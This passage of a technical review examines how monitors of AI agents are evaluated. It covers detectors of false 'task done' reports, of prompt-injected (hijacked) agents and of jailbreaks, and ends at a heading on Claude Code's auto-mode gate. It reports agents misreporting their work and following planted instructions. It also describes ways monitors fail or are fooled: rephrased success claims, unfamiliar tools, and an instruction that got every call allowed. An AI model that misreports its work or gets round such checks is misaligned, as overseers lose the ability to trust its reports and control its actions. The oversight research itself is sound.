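
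Partial AUC does not need a certified threshold, so Gao could have computed it from the existing test. Using it means assuming that the average detection rate over a range is a fair guide to the rate at the threshold the operator will use. With 28 safe test templates, the range up to a 10% false-alarm rate depends on the top three safe scores. The result might help a developer choose between two signals, but it would not give the gate a threshold.

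Collecting more safe cases is the most reliable remedy, and it is usually easy because an agent in daily use produces them constantly. It depends on the new cases being independent, resembling future ones and really being safe. Running the same 23 templates again would add runs but no new templates. A failed run wrongly marked as safe may have the highest score in the set, in which case its score becomes the threshold and reduces the number of detections.

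Safe cases are scarce on this benchmark, however. The three agents that Levy and colleagues tested completed 24% of tasks on average, and 15% without breaking a rule. A 1% false-alarm budget requires 299 safe cases. SuiteCRM has only 170 of the 375 tasks, so it would fall short even if an agent succeeded at every task and each counted as its own template.

Harmful cases are scarce almost everywhere else. If 0.2% of actions are harmful, finding 100 of them means checking about 50,000 actions, which takes more than 800 hours at a minute each. Developers can instead provoke or plant failures, but this assumes that artificial failures get the same scores as natural ones. That assumption is doubtful for harmful mispredictions, in which the agent sincerely expects a good outcome.

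### Extrapolating the tail

The remaining option is to fit a curve to the safe scores and use it to set a threshold above the highest score observed. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, describe a lung cancer dataset that is too small for any other approach. It has 31 patients with the rarer of two cancers, but limiting their misclassification rate to 5% would otherwise require holding back 59 patients from training. Their method assumes that the measurements in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread and correlations. This assumption removes the minimum sample size, but the guarantee depends on it.

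Extreme value theory assumes less. It uses the fact that, for many distributions, the part above a high enough point has approximately one of a few known shapes, whatever the rest looks like. Pugh, Fosdick and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, applied it to COVID-19 antibody tests with a target false-alarm rate of 0.5%. In one version, they take the score u that 10% of negative samples exceed and the average amount s by which those samples exceed it. Assuming that the tail falls off exponentially, the threshold for a false-alarm rate α is

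t = u + s·ln(0.10/α).

For α = 0.5%, the logarithm is 3.0, so the threshold is three average excesses above u.

In simulations with 50 or 200 negative samples, this kind of fit had the least bias at the 0.5% target, and methods based on normal curves were considerably biased. At a 5% target, reading the threshold off the sorted scores worked well. On real samples from one antibody test, the tail fit gave false alarms on 0.7% of negative samples and detected 27% of positive ones. A log-normal curve fitted to all the negative samples gave false alarms on 2.2% and detected 63%. Pugh and colleagues call the two false-alarm rates similar, but the difference is large for an operator with a fixed budget. The log-normal threshold detected more positive samples because it produced more than four times the permitted rate of false alarms.

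A threshold with low bias is about right on average over many datasets, but it can still be well over the false-alarm budget on any single dataset. The fit depends on the top five of 50 negative samples, and it would depend on the top two of Gao's 23 templates, so Gao's decision not to extrapolate seems right.

*Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026) studies error budgets so small that fewer than one error is expected in the sample. It covers missed positives, but the same argument applies to false alarms when the classes are swapped. With 100 safe cases and a 0.1% budget, a threshold at the highest score has less than a 10% chance of meeting the budget, and no rank-based rule can do better. The paper's method adds a margin above the highest score. With 100 cases and an exponential tail, the margin is about three times the average amount by which the top ten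 scores exceed the eleventh.

The method first tests whether the other class extends significantly beyond the highest score. If it doesn't, the margin is infinite and the classifier abstains, much as Gao's did. The theory requires a tail that is not heavy and that approaches its limiting shape quickly, which rules out log-normal scores, for example. Gruffaz and colleagues concede that these conditions are difficult and sometimes impossible to verify, and they treat their theorem more as motivation for the method than as a guarantee. The threshold also starts from the highest score, so one wrong label can shift it.

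Tail fits may be more useful as forecasts that an operator keeps correcting. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small test sets to estimate how often rare failures will occur in much larger deployments. It suggests updating the forecasts during deployment, when new data can show whether the fit holds. A gate's operator could start with an extrapolated threshold, then replace it with a certified one after collecting enough safe runs.

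### Overlapping scores and changed tasks

More safe templates would have let Gao set a threshold, but probably would not have produced a useful monitor. If the scores of safe and failed templates followed normal curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.874 would correspond to 63% detection at a 10% false-alarm rate, 49% at 5% and 24% at 1%. More data would not raise these rates, because many failed runs have the same scores as safe ones and only a better signal can separate them. In the refusal setting, which already had 372 safe calibration cases, Gao later moved more of the available data into calibration, but this did not raise the detection rate to a useful level.

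A larger sample also doesn't help when the agent's work changes, and on ST-WebAgentBench, adding a few rules could be enough of a change. Levy and colleagues found that agents completed 18.2% of tasks without a violation when one rule applied, but 7.1% when five or more did. A company that adds rules will therefore have a different mix of safe runs.

*Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)* extends the Neyman-Pearson rule to shifted data in order to choose high-risk patients for treatment. Any such correction needs information about the new cases or an assumption about how they differ from the old ones. Without either, the operator has to recalibrate, which for a 1% false-alarm budget again takes at least 299 safe runs of the new work.

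## False reports of success: detection against the share of runs reviewed

An operator with too few safe runs to certify a threshold can still decide how many runs people will review. Ranking all runs by an uncertainty signal and reviewing the top 10% requires no labels, and the operator knows the workload in advance. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) rates two kinds of monitor this way and concludes that a simple text classifier catches four to eight times as many failures as the best language-model judge for the same amount of review.

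The failures are false successes, in which a customer-service agent says a task is done but the database shows otherwise. For example, an airline agent may confirm a $686 refund that the database has no record of. The desktop agent that CURA monitored similarly claimed success at the end of 64 of its 71 failed runs. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding-agent sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 23% of the misaligned episodes, and notes that Anthropic now scores its models on false completion claims.

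In a false success, the agent is wrong about what has already happened, whereas in a harmful misprediction it is wrong about what will happen. The monitor's job is much the same in both cases, because the agent's own account gives nobody a reason to check the run.

### How the runs got their labels

Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight families of models from the public leaderboard of the benchmark τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). In each run, a simulated customer asks an agent for help with a task such as changing a flight, returning an order or fixing a phone, and a program compares the system's final state with the expected one. The final state was right in 8,146 runs, and the other 1,730 failed.

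Advani then sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. A failure counted as a false success if the message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" and no phrase such as "I cannot" or "unable to process". This gave 616 false successes. Another 753 were honest failures, where only the second kind of phrase appeared, and 361 were ambiguous. A person who read 200 of the failed runs agreed with 91.5% of their labels.

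That check covers what the agent claimed, but whether the claim was false depends on the benchmark's answer key, which has had errors. *SABER* (2025) found contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks of the original τ-bench, and Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for those tasks lists known problems in 24 of the 50. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* later corrected wrong expected actions in the airline, retail and telecom tasks.

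A correct answer key can also omit a legitimate solution. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models in Advani's corpus, sometimes found an indirect way to make a change that it was supposed to refuse under the benchmark. According to Anthropic, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*, the benchmark scored this as a failure because the solution was unanticipated. If the agent then truthfully reported the change, the report would count as a false success under Advani's rule. Some of the 616 are probably errors of this kind, though nobody has counted them.

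### A word-based detector and five judges

The detector uses only the text of the agent's last message, without any database information. It splits the message into words and two-word phrases, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and passes the result to 300 decision trees trained to separate false successes from true ones. Its AUROC was 0.940 when other runs of the same tasks appeared in the training data, and 0.825 on unseen tasks. A linear model (0.849) and a fine-tuned neural network with 184 million parameters (0.827) did about as well on unseen tasks. All three transferred poorly between airline and retail tasks, with AUROCs below 0.70.

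Part of the detector's performance may come from recognizing the kind of task. Telecom runs make up 44% of the true successes but only 15 of the 616 false ones. An alarm that fired on every airline and retail run and on no telecom run would catch 98% of the false successes and raise false alarms on 56% of the true ones. It would have an AUROC of 0.71 without using any evidence about how a run went.

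The labels create another shortcut, because every false success contains a completion phrase by definition, while a true success need not, for instance when the right outcome was to refuse a request. Advani tested for this in two ways. Removing the detector's 30 most important features lowered AUROC by 0.001, and hiding the last message left AUROC at 0.924. These results suggest that the detector doesn't rely heavily on the phrases, but the tests appear to use tasks that were also in the training data, so it could still have learned which tasks tend to go wrong.

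The judges were five language models that read a run and output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, with a confidence score. Advani tested each model with five prompts, and three of the models also with the benchmark's full task specification. The best of these 28 combinations was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's last message removed. Its AUROC was 0.640, compared with 0.576 when the message was included, so the agent's confident ending seems to have made its judgments worse. Choosing the best of 28 combinations on the same test runs slightly overstates the judge's performance.

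### Detection at three flag rates

An alarm-budget curve starts from a ranking of all runs, most suspicious first. For each share of runs sent to review (the flag rate), the curve shows the share of all false successes that are in the reviewed group. Banks have long used the same plot to evaluate credit scores. Engelmann, Hayden and Tasche (2003), in *Measuring the Discriminative Power of Rating Systems*, call it the cumulative accuracy profile. In their case, it shows how many of the borrowers who later defaulted were among the lowest-rated 10%, 20% and so on. Marketers use a similar plot, the lift chart, to decide how many households should get an advertisement.

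The usual summary of the bank's curve is the accuracy ratio, which divides the area between the curve and random selection by the corresponding area for a perfect score. Engelmann and colleagues prove that this ratio equals 2·AUROC − 1, so it ranks signals exactly as AUROC does and has the same drawback. The curve is useful to an operator only for the detection rate it shows at the budget.

Advani reads it at three flag rates, with 95% intervals in brackets:

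| Flag rate | Detector: detection | Detector: precision | Judge: detection | Judge: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% (43–59) | 72% (57–86) | 6% (3–10) | 56% (22–89) |
| 10% | 72% (63–80) | 50% (40–60) | 13% (8–17) | 58% (32–79) |
| 20% | 89% (82–95) | 31% (24–38) | 25% (18–31) | 55% (39–71) |

Dividing the detection rates gives ratios of 8.5, 5.5 and 3.6, the source of the claimed four- to eightfold advantage.

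But the precision columns don't fit this reading. At a 10% flag rate, the detector catches over five times as many false successes as the judge, yet a smaller share of its flags is correct. If both had flagged 100 of the same 1,000 runs, the one that caught more false successes would have the higher precision, so the two monitors can't have been tested on the same mix of runs.

### What the base rate allows

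With π for the base rate, here the share of runs that are false successes, the flag rate f is

f = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR.

FPR can't be negative, so π·TPR can't exceed f. Even a perfect signal is therefore limited to

TPR ≤ f/π,

or 100% where f/π is larger than one. If 40% of runs are false successes and reviewers see 10% of all runs, they can find at most a quarter of the false successes. Pinocchio's results on financial questions reached this limit. Checking the least confident 10% of answers found only 18% of the errors, which sounds poor, but 56% of the answers were wrong, and no ranking could have found more.

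Random flagging makes TPR and FPR both equal to f, the share of runs reviewed, so reviewing a random 10% of runs catches about 10% of the false successes. A detection rate means little until one subtracts this baseline, as Mohammadi (2026) shows in *trajectory-judge*. Mohammadi inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and showed a language-model judge only the request and the final reply. On four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of cases. It received the same text as for the correct runs, so these figures were its flag rates on correct runs.

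Precision equals π·TPR/f, and rearranging gives

π = precision × f / TPR.

A reader can therefore work out the base rate of a test from one row of published results.

### Two test sets behind one comparison

The three rows give base rates of 7.1%, 6.9% and 7.0% for the detector. For the judge they give 47%, 45% and 44%, which differ by no more than rounding would produce.

The paper's description of its data confirms both. The detector had to separate 616 false successes from 8,146 true ones, a base rate of 7.0%. Advani tested the judges on 295 runs, with roughly 95 false successes, 105 true successes and 105 honest failures. These add up to 305, so one of the counts must be too high. With 85 false successes, the total is right and the judge's results also come out exactly: 5 correct alarms out of 9, 11 out of 19, and 21 out of 38. The comparison leaves out the honest failures, so the judge's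 base rate was 85 out of 190, or 45%.

On those 190 runs, a perfect monitor would have caught 11%, 22% and 45% of the false successes at the three flag rates. The judge caught 6%, 13% and 25%, a little over half of what was possible. No monitor could have caught twice as many as the judge on this set, so a fourfold advantage was impossible.

To compare the monitors fairly, one can solve the flag-rate equation for the false-alarm rate:

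FPR = (f − π·TPR) / (1 − π).

At a 10% flag rate, the detector's false-alarm rate is (0.10 − 0.07 × 0.72)/0.93, or 5.3%. The judge raised false alarms on 8 of 105 true successes, or 7.6%.

| Flag rate in its own test | Detector: detection | Detector: false-alarm rate | Judge: detection | Judge: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 1.5% | 6% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 72% | 5.3% | 13% | 7.6% |
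| 20% | 89% | 14.8% | 25% | 16.2% |

In every row the detector catches more and raises fewer false alarms, so its lead doesn't depend on the different base rates.

### What remains of the advantage

The judge's performance on the detector's traffic can be estimated by joining its operating points with straight lines and setting the base rate to 7%. The judge would then catch about 8%, 16% and 28% of false successes at flag rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, giving the detector a 6.6-fold, 4.6-fold and 3.2-fold advantage. The original ratios were only somewhat too high, even though they compared figures with very different ceilings. This was partly luck, because the judge is so close to random that its detection rate stays near the flag rate whatever the base rate is.

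The detector's figures need a larger correction, because its three operating points seem to come from tasks it had already seen in training. If the scores of true and false successes follow normal curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.94 predicts detection rates of 51%, 72% and 88% at the detector's false-alarm rates, almost exactly the reported figures. An AUROC of 0.825, the value for unseen tasks, would give about 30%, 45% and 64% at the three flag rates. The detector would then catch roughly two to four times as many false successes as the judge, which catches an estimated 8%, 16% and 28%.

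Which estimate applies depends on the operator's traffic. The test with familiar tasks is the closer match for a support desk that handles the same few requests every day, while the test with unfamiliar tasks better fits a desk that has just added a product.

The ratios also depend on very few runs. The judge caught 5, 11 and 21 false successes, and each of its precision intervals includes 45%, the precision of random flagging on its test set. Its AUROC of 0.640 is better evidence that it has some skill. The standard error on 190 runs is 0.042 by the formula Engelmann and colleagues give for a signal with no information, so 0.640 is more than three standard errors above chance. The detector's AUROC on the judge's test set was 0.834. This is the most direct comparison in the paper, and it supports a clear lead for the detector but doesn't measure the size of that lead at a given budget.

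Advani presents AppWorld, a benchmark of coding agents that use personal apps, as a second confirmation, with an AUROC on unseen tasks of 0.953 for the detector and 0.537 for the best judge. But this test compares false successes with honest failures and contains no successful runs. The judges were asked whether the agent completed its task, so the right answer was always no. A perfect judge would give every run the same score and get an AUROC of 0.5. The detector learned to predict whether a failed agent had reported success or failure, which an operator can read directly in the agent's status field. The result shows that false successes are common among coding agents, but it doesn't show whether the detector or the judges detect them better.

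A weak judge in one study doesn't show that judges in general are ineffective. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step of a run, it flagged every fault of the four types it had been guessing at, and none of 100 correct runs. A similar instruction didn't help Advani's judges, whose best AUROC with it was 0.590. Mohammadi inserted the faults one at a time into scripted runs, which probably makes them easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes.

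One weakness of the detector is that it relies on how agents phrase their messages. Advani took 50 failed runs that the agent had reported honestly and had GPT-4o rewrite the last messages as confident reports of success, which in effect made them false successes. The detector rated only 10 of the 50 as more likely false than true. An agent update that changes the usual phrasing could also cause the detector to miss false successes.

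### Choosing between a flag rate and a false-alarm rate

A flag-rate budget suits a team with fixed reviewing hours. If the team can read 500 of the day's 10,000 runs, the flag rate is 5%. The team can then set the threshold at the score that 5% of recent runs exceed, without knowing which of those runs were safe.

The flag rate can be used even when nobody knows how many cases there are to find. *ROC Curve, Lift Chart and Calibration Plot* (Vuk and Curk, 2006) gives the example of a marketing agency that can count the sales from households it contacted but not the buyers it missed. The agency can't compute a detection rate, but it can plot sales against advertisements sent. An operator looking for false successes is in the same position, and can compare two signals on the same runs by reviewing the top 5% under each and counting the real cases, because the unknown total is the same for both.

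*Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses flag rates in this way for answers to financial questions. With reviewers checking 20% of the answers, a probe of the model's internal activations caught 7.5 percentage points more of Qwen3-8B's errors than the model's own estimate of whether it was right (interval 3.4 to 11.6). Both signals ranked the same answers, so the gain can't come from a difference in the maximum share of errors they could catch.

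When comparing monitors across datasets, it is safer to fix the false-alarm rate than the share of runs reviewed. Vuk and Curk point out that the ROC curve doesn't depend on the ratio of positives to negatives, whereas the lift chart does. If Advani had set both monitors to a 5% false-alarm rate, the different base rates of the two test sets wouldn't have affected the comparison, though the positives and negatives would still have had to be of similar difficulty in both sets.

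The choice between a fixed flag rate and a fixed threshold also matters when failures suddenly become more common. Suppose a faulty update raises the share of false successes from 7% to 30%, and the detector separates them from real successes as well as before. If the flag rate stays at 10%, detection drops from 72% to about 32%, because flagging 10% of runs can catch at most a third of the false successes. If the threshold stays the same, detection stays at 72%, but the detector flags about 25% of runs, so the team has to review two and a half times as many. Even if the team can't review them all, the rise in flagged runs shows that something has changed.

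When harm is rare, the flag rate and the false-alarm rate are nearly equal. If a monitor flags 1% of 10,000 actions, 20 of which are harmful, it raises 100 alarms. Between 80 and 100 of those are false, so the false-alarm rate is between 0.8% and 1.0%. The two rates differ widely mainly in test sets, which contain a much larger share of failures than ordinary traffic. Anyone who publishes a detection rate at a given flag rate should therefore also state the base rate, so that operators with different traffic can convert the result.

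## Detectors of hijacked agents when the safe traffic changes

Converting a monitor's results to a new base rate works only if the safe cases stay the same. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) varied both the base rate and the safe cases. A hijacked agent follows instructions that someone planted in the data it reads. Hijacking differs from a harmful misprediction because the agent is pursuing the wrong goal instead of misjudging a consequence, but both require a monitor to find a few bad cases among many safe ones.

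Published tests rarely resemble that situation. In eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share.

### The sessions and the detectors

Most of the data come from *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), for which a language model wrote 12,536 sessions of agents using email, banking, web, coding and medical tools. Some safe sessions are ordinary. Others, called hard negatives, are legitimate but look suspicious, as when a colleague asks the agent to forward a document to the company's own audit address. In a third group, the agent reads a planted instruction and refuses to follow it. The main test pool has 831 hijacked sessions, 600 ordinary ones and 225 hard negatives. Abbasi and colleagues scored the refusals separately.

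The behavioral detector uses ten features that don't name any tool, such as session length and the share of calls that seem to change something. The combined detector adds counts of each tool used. The sequence detector, a small recurrent network, also uses the order of the calls. The text detector weighs every word and two-word phrase in the session. The study also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request.

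Each trained detector's threshold was the score that 80% of the hijacked training sessions reached. AlignmentCheck used its own rule, which flags a session if any action looks wrong. The last two columns assume that 2% of sessions are hijacked:

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 294 | 5.4% |
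| Combined | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 203 | 7.6% |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 58 | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 233 | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 324 | 5.4% |
| Text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 15 | 100% |

The text detector's strong result is unreliable because each category of session has its own wording. The word "2026", for example, appears in 74% of ordinary training sessions but under 5% of hijacked ones. On recorded runs from AgentDojo, the office simulation that Gao also used, the same detector had an AUROC of 0.520 and raised no alarms.

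### From a false-alarm rate to precision

At a 2% base rate, 1,000 sessions contain 20 hijacked and 980 safe ones. The combined detector catches about 15 of the 20 and raises about 188 false alarms, or 12.2 for every hijacked session it catches. In the test pool, where half of the sessions are hijacked, the same detection and false-alarm rates give a precision of 80%.

The sequence detector does much better, with about 44 false alarms for 14 real alerts. But its threshold was set to catch 80% of hijacked sessions and caught only 68%, probably because the network had overfitted the training sessions. A threshold chosen for a target detection rate can therefore miss that target on new cases, as can one chosen for a false-alarm budget.

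Dividing the real alerts by the false ones separates the detector's contribution from the base rate's. With π for the base rate,

real alerts / false alerts = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR / FPR].

Half of all alerts are real when this ratio is 1, which requires

FPR = TPR × π / (1 − π).

| Base rate | TPR/FPR needed | Highest false-alarm rate at 80% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 8.9% |
| 2% | 49 | 1.6% |
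| 0.1% | 999 | 0.08% |

The combined detector's TPR/FPR is 4 and the sequence detector's is 15, so at a 2% base rate only about 8% and 23% of their alerts, respectively, would be real. At a 0.1% base rate, the combined detector's precision would be 0.4%, or about one real alert in every 250.

A stricter threshold would raise precision but reduce detections. If safe and hijacked scores follow normal curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.936 corresponds to 68% detection at a 4.5% false-alarm rate, which is what the sequence detector achieved. On the same assumption, a threshold strict enough to make half of its alerts real would lower its detection rate to about 40% at a 2% base rate and about 3% at a 0.1% base rate. The 3% figure is only a rough guide because it depends on the far tail of the curve.

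A detector would have to run on about 3,700 safe sessions without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that it meets the 0.08% limit. The text detector raised none on 825, so its false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.4%. Its precision at a 0.1% base rate could then be as low as about 15%.

### Which safe sessions were in the test

The combined detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary safe sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. Hard negatives made up 27% of the safe sessions, so the overall false-alarm rate was 19.2%. At a 2% base rate, the detector's precision would have been 11.7% if all the safe sessions had been ordinary and 3.9% if all had been hard negatives.

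For these two groups, precision depends less on the mix of safe cases than on the base rate, although Abbasi and colleagues conclude that the mix matters as much. Replacing every ordinary session with a hard negative cuts precision to a third, while lowering the base rate from 2% to 0.1% cuts it to a nineteenth. The mix can change precision by a factor of at most 3.3 here, the ratio between the detector's highest and lowest false-alarm rates. Still, a test pool made up only of hard negatives would lower the combined detector's precision as much as halving the base rate, and few papers describe their safe cases in enough detail for readers to notice.

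How much the mix matters also depends on the detector. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested a simple classifier that relies mainly on whether the agent sends something to an outside address. It flagged 10.5% of ordinary sessions and 11.6% of hard negatives. The rates are close because few hard negatives involve outside addresses. By contrast, a language model they used to check the labels rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, often because the content looked suspicious. The hard negatives are also a narrow group, since three-quarters of them mention $5,000. A detector's false-alarm rate on them may be a poor guide to its rate on other legitimate requests that look odd.

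AlignmentCheck shows the effect of changing the safe sessions altogether. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the same decision rule, it detected 87% of hijacked sessions in AgentDrift and 88% in AgentDojo, but its false-alarm rate was 31.3% on AgentDrift's safe sessions and 3.8% on AgentDojo's. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 5.4% on AgentDrift and 32% on AgentDojo, although the AgentDojo figure could be anywhere from 20% to 59% because it is based on only 392 safe runs. Each false-alarm rate therefore depends on the particular population of safe sessions as well as on the monitor.

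AUROC depends on the kind of safe cases in the test set, though not on the base rate. The combined detector, trained on AgentDrift, had an AUROC of 0.473 on AgentDojo when the safe runs contained no attacks. Counting another 4,987 runs, in which an attack failed, as safe raised the same detector's AUROC to 0.626. Researchers disagree about whether such runs should count as safe. An analyst might well want an alert about a failed attack, in which case counting it as a false alarm penalizes the detector for a useful alert.

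### New tools

The largest changes came from tools the detectors had never seen. Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names in the test sessions and kept the thresholds fixed. With every name hidden, the combined detector's false-alarm rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%, and the sequence detector's rose sixteenfold, from 4.5% to 73.7%. Here, a change in the safe traffic matters about as much as a large change in the base rate.

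The sequence detector represents every unfamiliar tool by the same placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in training, so its effect on the score was largely arbitrary. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674, below the 0.830 of the behavioral detector, which ignores tool names. The more elaborate detectors had already lost their advantage when about half of the tool calls were unfamiliar.

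A simple remedy is to hide some tool names during training. When Abbasi and colleagues randomly replaced a fifth of them with the placeholder, the false-alarm rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% however many names they hid. AUROC with all names visible was 0.943, so the remedy did not worsen detection on familiar tools. With all names hidden, AUROC was still only 0.794.

### Curated prompts and real users' prompts

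Safe traffic can differ from the calibration data even when no tools are involved. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce content it would normally refuse. They set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm budget using either 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, or about 1,000 real users' prompts from ToxicChat, then measured false alarms on 500 other ToxicChat prompts. For a 1% budget, they report results only for thresholds set on real users' prompts.

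The following figures are for a linear probe of the model's activations. Detection is averaged over twelve kinds of jailbreak:

| Model | Curated, 5%: false alarms | Detection | Real users, 5%: false alarms | Detection | Real users, 1%: false alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95% | 4.0% | 71% | 1.2% | 36% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88% | 3.0% | 68% | 0.4% | 42% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 77% | 2.8% | 51% | 0.8% | 29% |
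| Vicuna | 16.4% | 77% | about 5% | 40% | 1.2% | 19% |

The threshold set on curated prompts gave two and a half to four times as many false alarms as intended. It also made detection look better, because a lower threshold flags more jailbreaks as well as more safe prompts. On Llama-2, a developer who tested only on curated prompts could report 95% detection at a 5% false-alarm budget, but the probe would flag a fifth of real users' safe prompts. When false alarms on real users' prompts are kept within 5%, the same probe detects 71% of jailbreaks. If 2% of prompts were jailbreaks, its precision would be about 9% with the curated threshold, 26% with the threshold set on real users' prompts for a 5% budget, and 38% with the one for a 1% budget.

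Another detector, MTK, compares a prompt's path through the model's layers with the paths of known prompts. With curated thresholds, its false-alarm rates ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% on ToxicChat but stayed close to the intended 5% on held-out Dolly prompts.

A 5% threshold set on only 200 calibration prompts could give a false-alarm rate of up to about 9% by chance, but most of the measured rates were higher. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, its false-alarm rate was lower than with Dolly, so sample size doesn't explain the gap. MTK and the probe may have exceeded 5% partly because both had Dolly prompts among their safe reference examples, which would make other Dolly prompts look unusually safe. Gao's AgentDojo threshold exceeded a 10% budget on unfamiliar tasks, which suggests that a change of task can have a similar effect.

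A threshold set on curated prompts can also flag too few prompts. With such a threshold, the detector HiddenDetect had a false-alarm rate of only 2.6% on Mistral and detected 3.7% of jailbreaks. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts raised detection to 9.4%.

Detection rates depend on the population in the same way. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on one family of jailbreaks but detected only 11% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. At a false-alarm rate of 7.6%, it detected all of them, because nearly the whole family had scored just below the first threshold. An average over twelve families would therefore poorly predict the detection rate for anyone facing mainly that one.

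### Precision-recall curves as an answer

A common response is to plot precision against the detection rate (recall). In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue that ROC plots can mislead when safe cases are far more numerous, because readers misjudge what a high share of correctly passed safe cases implies. If 2% of the test sessions were hijacked, the combined detector's 12 false alerts per real one would appear on a precision-recall plot as a precision of 7.6%.

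The weakness of average precision, a summary of the precision-recall curve, is that it changes with the share of positives in the data. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) computed average precision and AUROC for one set of scores, repeating the safe cases until positives made up 1% of the data instead of 50%. Average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354, while AUROC stayed at 0.866. Someone comparing two papers could easily mistake such a drop for a difference between detectors.

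Average precision gives more weight than AUROC to the region an operator cares about. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* proves that the area under the precision-recall curve divides each false-alarm rate by the flag rate at that threshold, so errors among the highest scores count most. The paper also proves that if harm is much more common in one group of cases than in another, the area mainly rewards improvements within the first group. If a company's agents do both risky database work and routine email, choosing a monitor by this area would favor the one that is better on databases. That may be reasonable if a single team reviews all the alarms, but less so if each department relies on the monitor separately. The area also covers all detection rates, including those reachable only with more alarms than reviewers could handle.

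The dependence on the base rate is easy to remove. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) recomputes precision for any chosen base rate by reweighting the false alarms. Using this method, Abbasi and colleagues calculated an average precision for the combined detector of 0.523 at a base rate of 10%, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) instead plots the precision of one operating point against the base rate on a logarithmic axis, which suits an operator who knows only roughly how common harm is.

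No such formula corrects for a different mix of safe cases. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) calculate that a language-model judge of coding agents would have a precision of 60% if 8.1% of runs were harmful, as in their large test set. They measured the judge's false-alarm rate, 5.6%, on 108 clean runs of the same tasks as the harmful runs. But 91% of the safe runs in the large set are ordinary runs, on which they did not measure it. The judge may have a lower false-alarm rate on those, in which case 60% is too low. The small sample adds uncertainty too, since six false alarms in 108 runs are consistent with a precision between about 42% and 80%.

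### What a reader needs to recompute precision

A published precision can be converted to another base rate only if the paper also gives the base rate of its test set, and even then only for the same mix of safe cases. It is more useful to report the detection rate at a fixed threshold and the false-alarm rate for each kind of safe case, with the number of cases behind each rate. The paper should also describe the data used to set the threshold. If a share w₁ of an operator's safe sessions is of the first kind, w₂ of the second and so on, the overall false-alarm rate is

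FPR = w₁·FPR₁ + w₂·FPR₂ + …

and precision follows from the usual formula. Suppose an operator expects 5% of safe sessions to resemble the hard negatives and 0.5% of all sessions to be hijacked. The combined detector's false-alarm rate would be 0.95 × 11.8% + 0.05 × 38.7%, or 13.1%. Its precision would be 2.9%, which means about 34 false alerts for each real one.

Reporting detection rates by attack type matters for the same reason. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's classifier caught 88% of hijacks in which the agent kept working for the attacker to the end, but only 8% of those in which the agent soon returned to the user's task.

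Published tables don't give false-alarm rates for sessions that nobody has tested, such as those with a newly added tool. If harm is rare, the operator can estimate this rate without labels from the share of new sessions that the detector flags. Raising the threshold until the flag rate returns to normal restores the workload, but may not restore the detection rate. Abbasi and colleagues tried this on kinds of work that the detectors had not been trained on, using 200 unlabeled sessions to set each threshold. At a 2% base rate, the sequence detector caught only 12% to 27% of hijacked sessions, depending on the kind of work.

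## Claude Code's auto mode: a gate on actions in daily use

Most of the monitors described so far ran only on recorded or simulated work. Anthropic has deployed a gate on the actions that its coding agent, Claude Code, takes on users' own computers, and has published the gate's error rates. Claude Code used to ask users before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests, and people who see many of them stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a second language model, the classifier, decides instead.

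The classifier decides whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it. It doesn't estimate how likely the agent's forecast is to be wrong, so auto mode is not an uncertainty signal. *Ajar* (2026), a test of several defenses for agents, shows how much authorization matters. Auto mode allowed every call when the researchers put the instruction for it in the user's message. The published rates are still useful to anyone designing a gate, because they show which operating point a company chose for blocking real actions, and why.

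### Which actions skip the classifier

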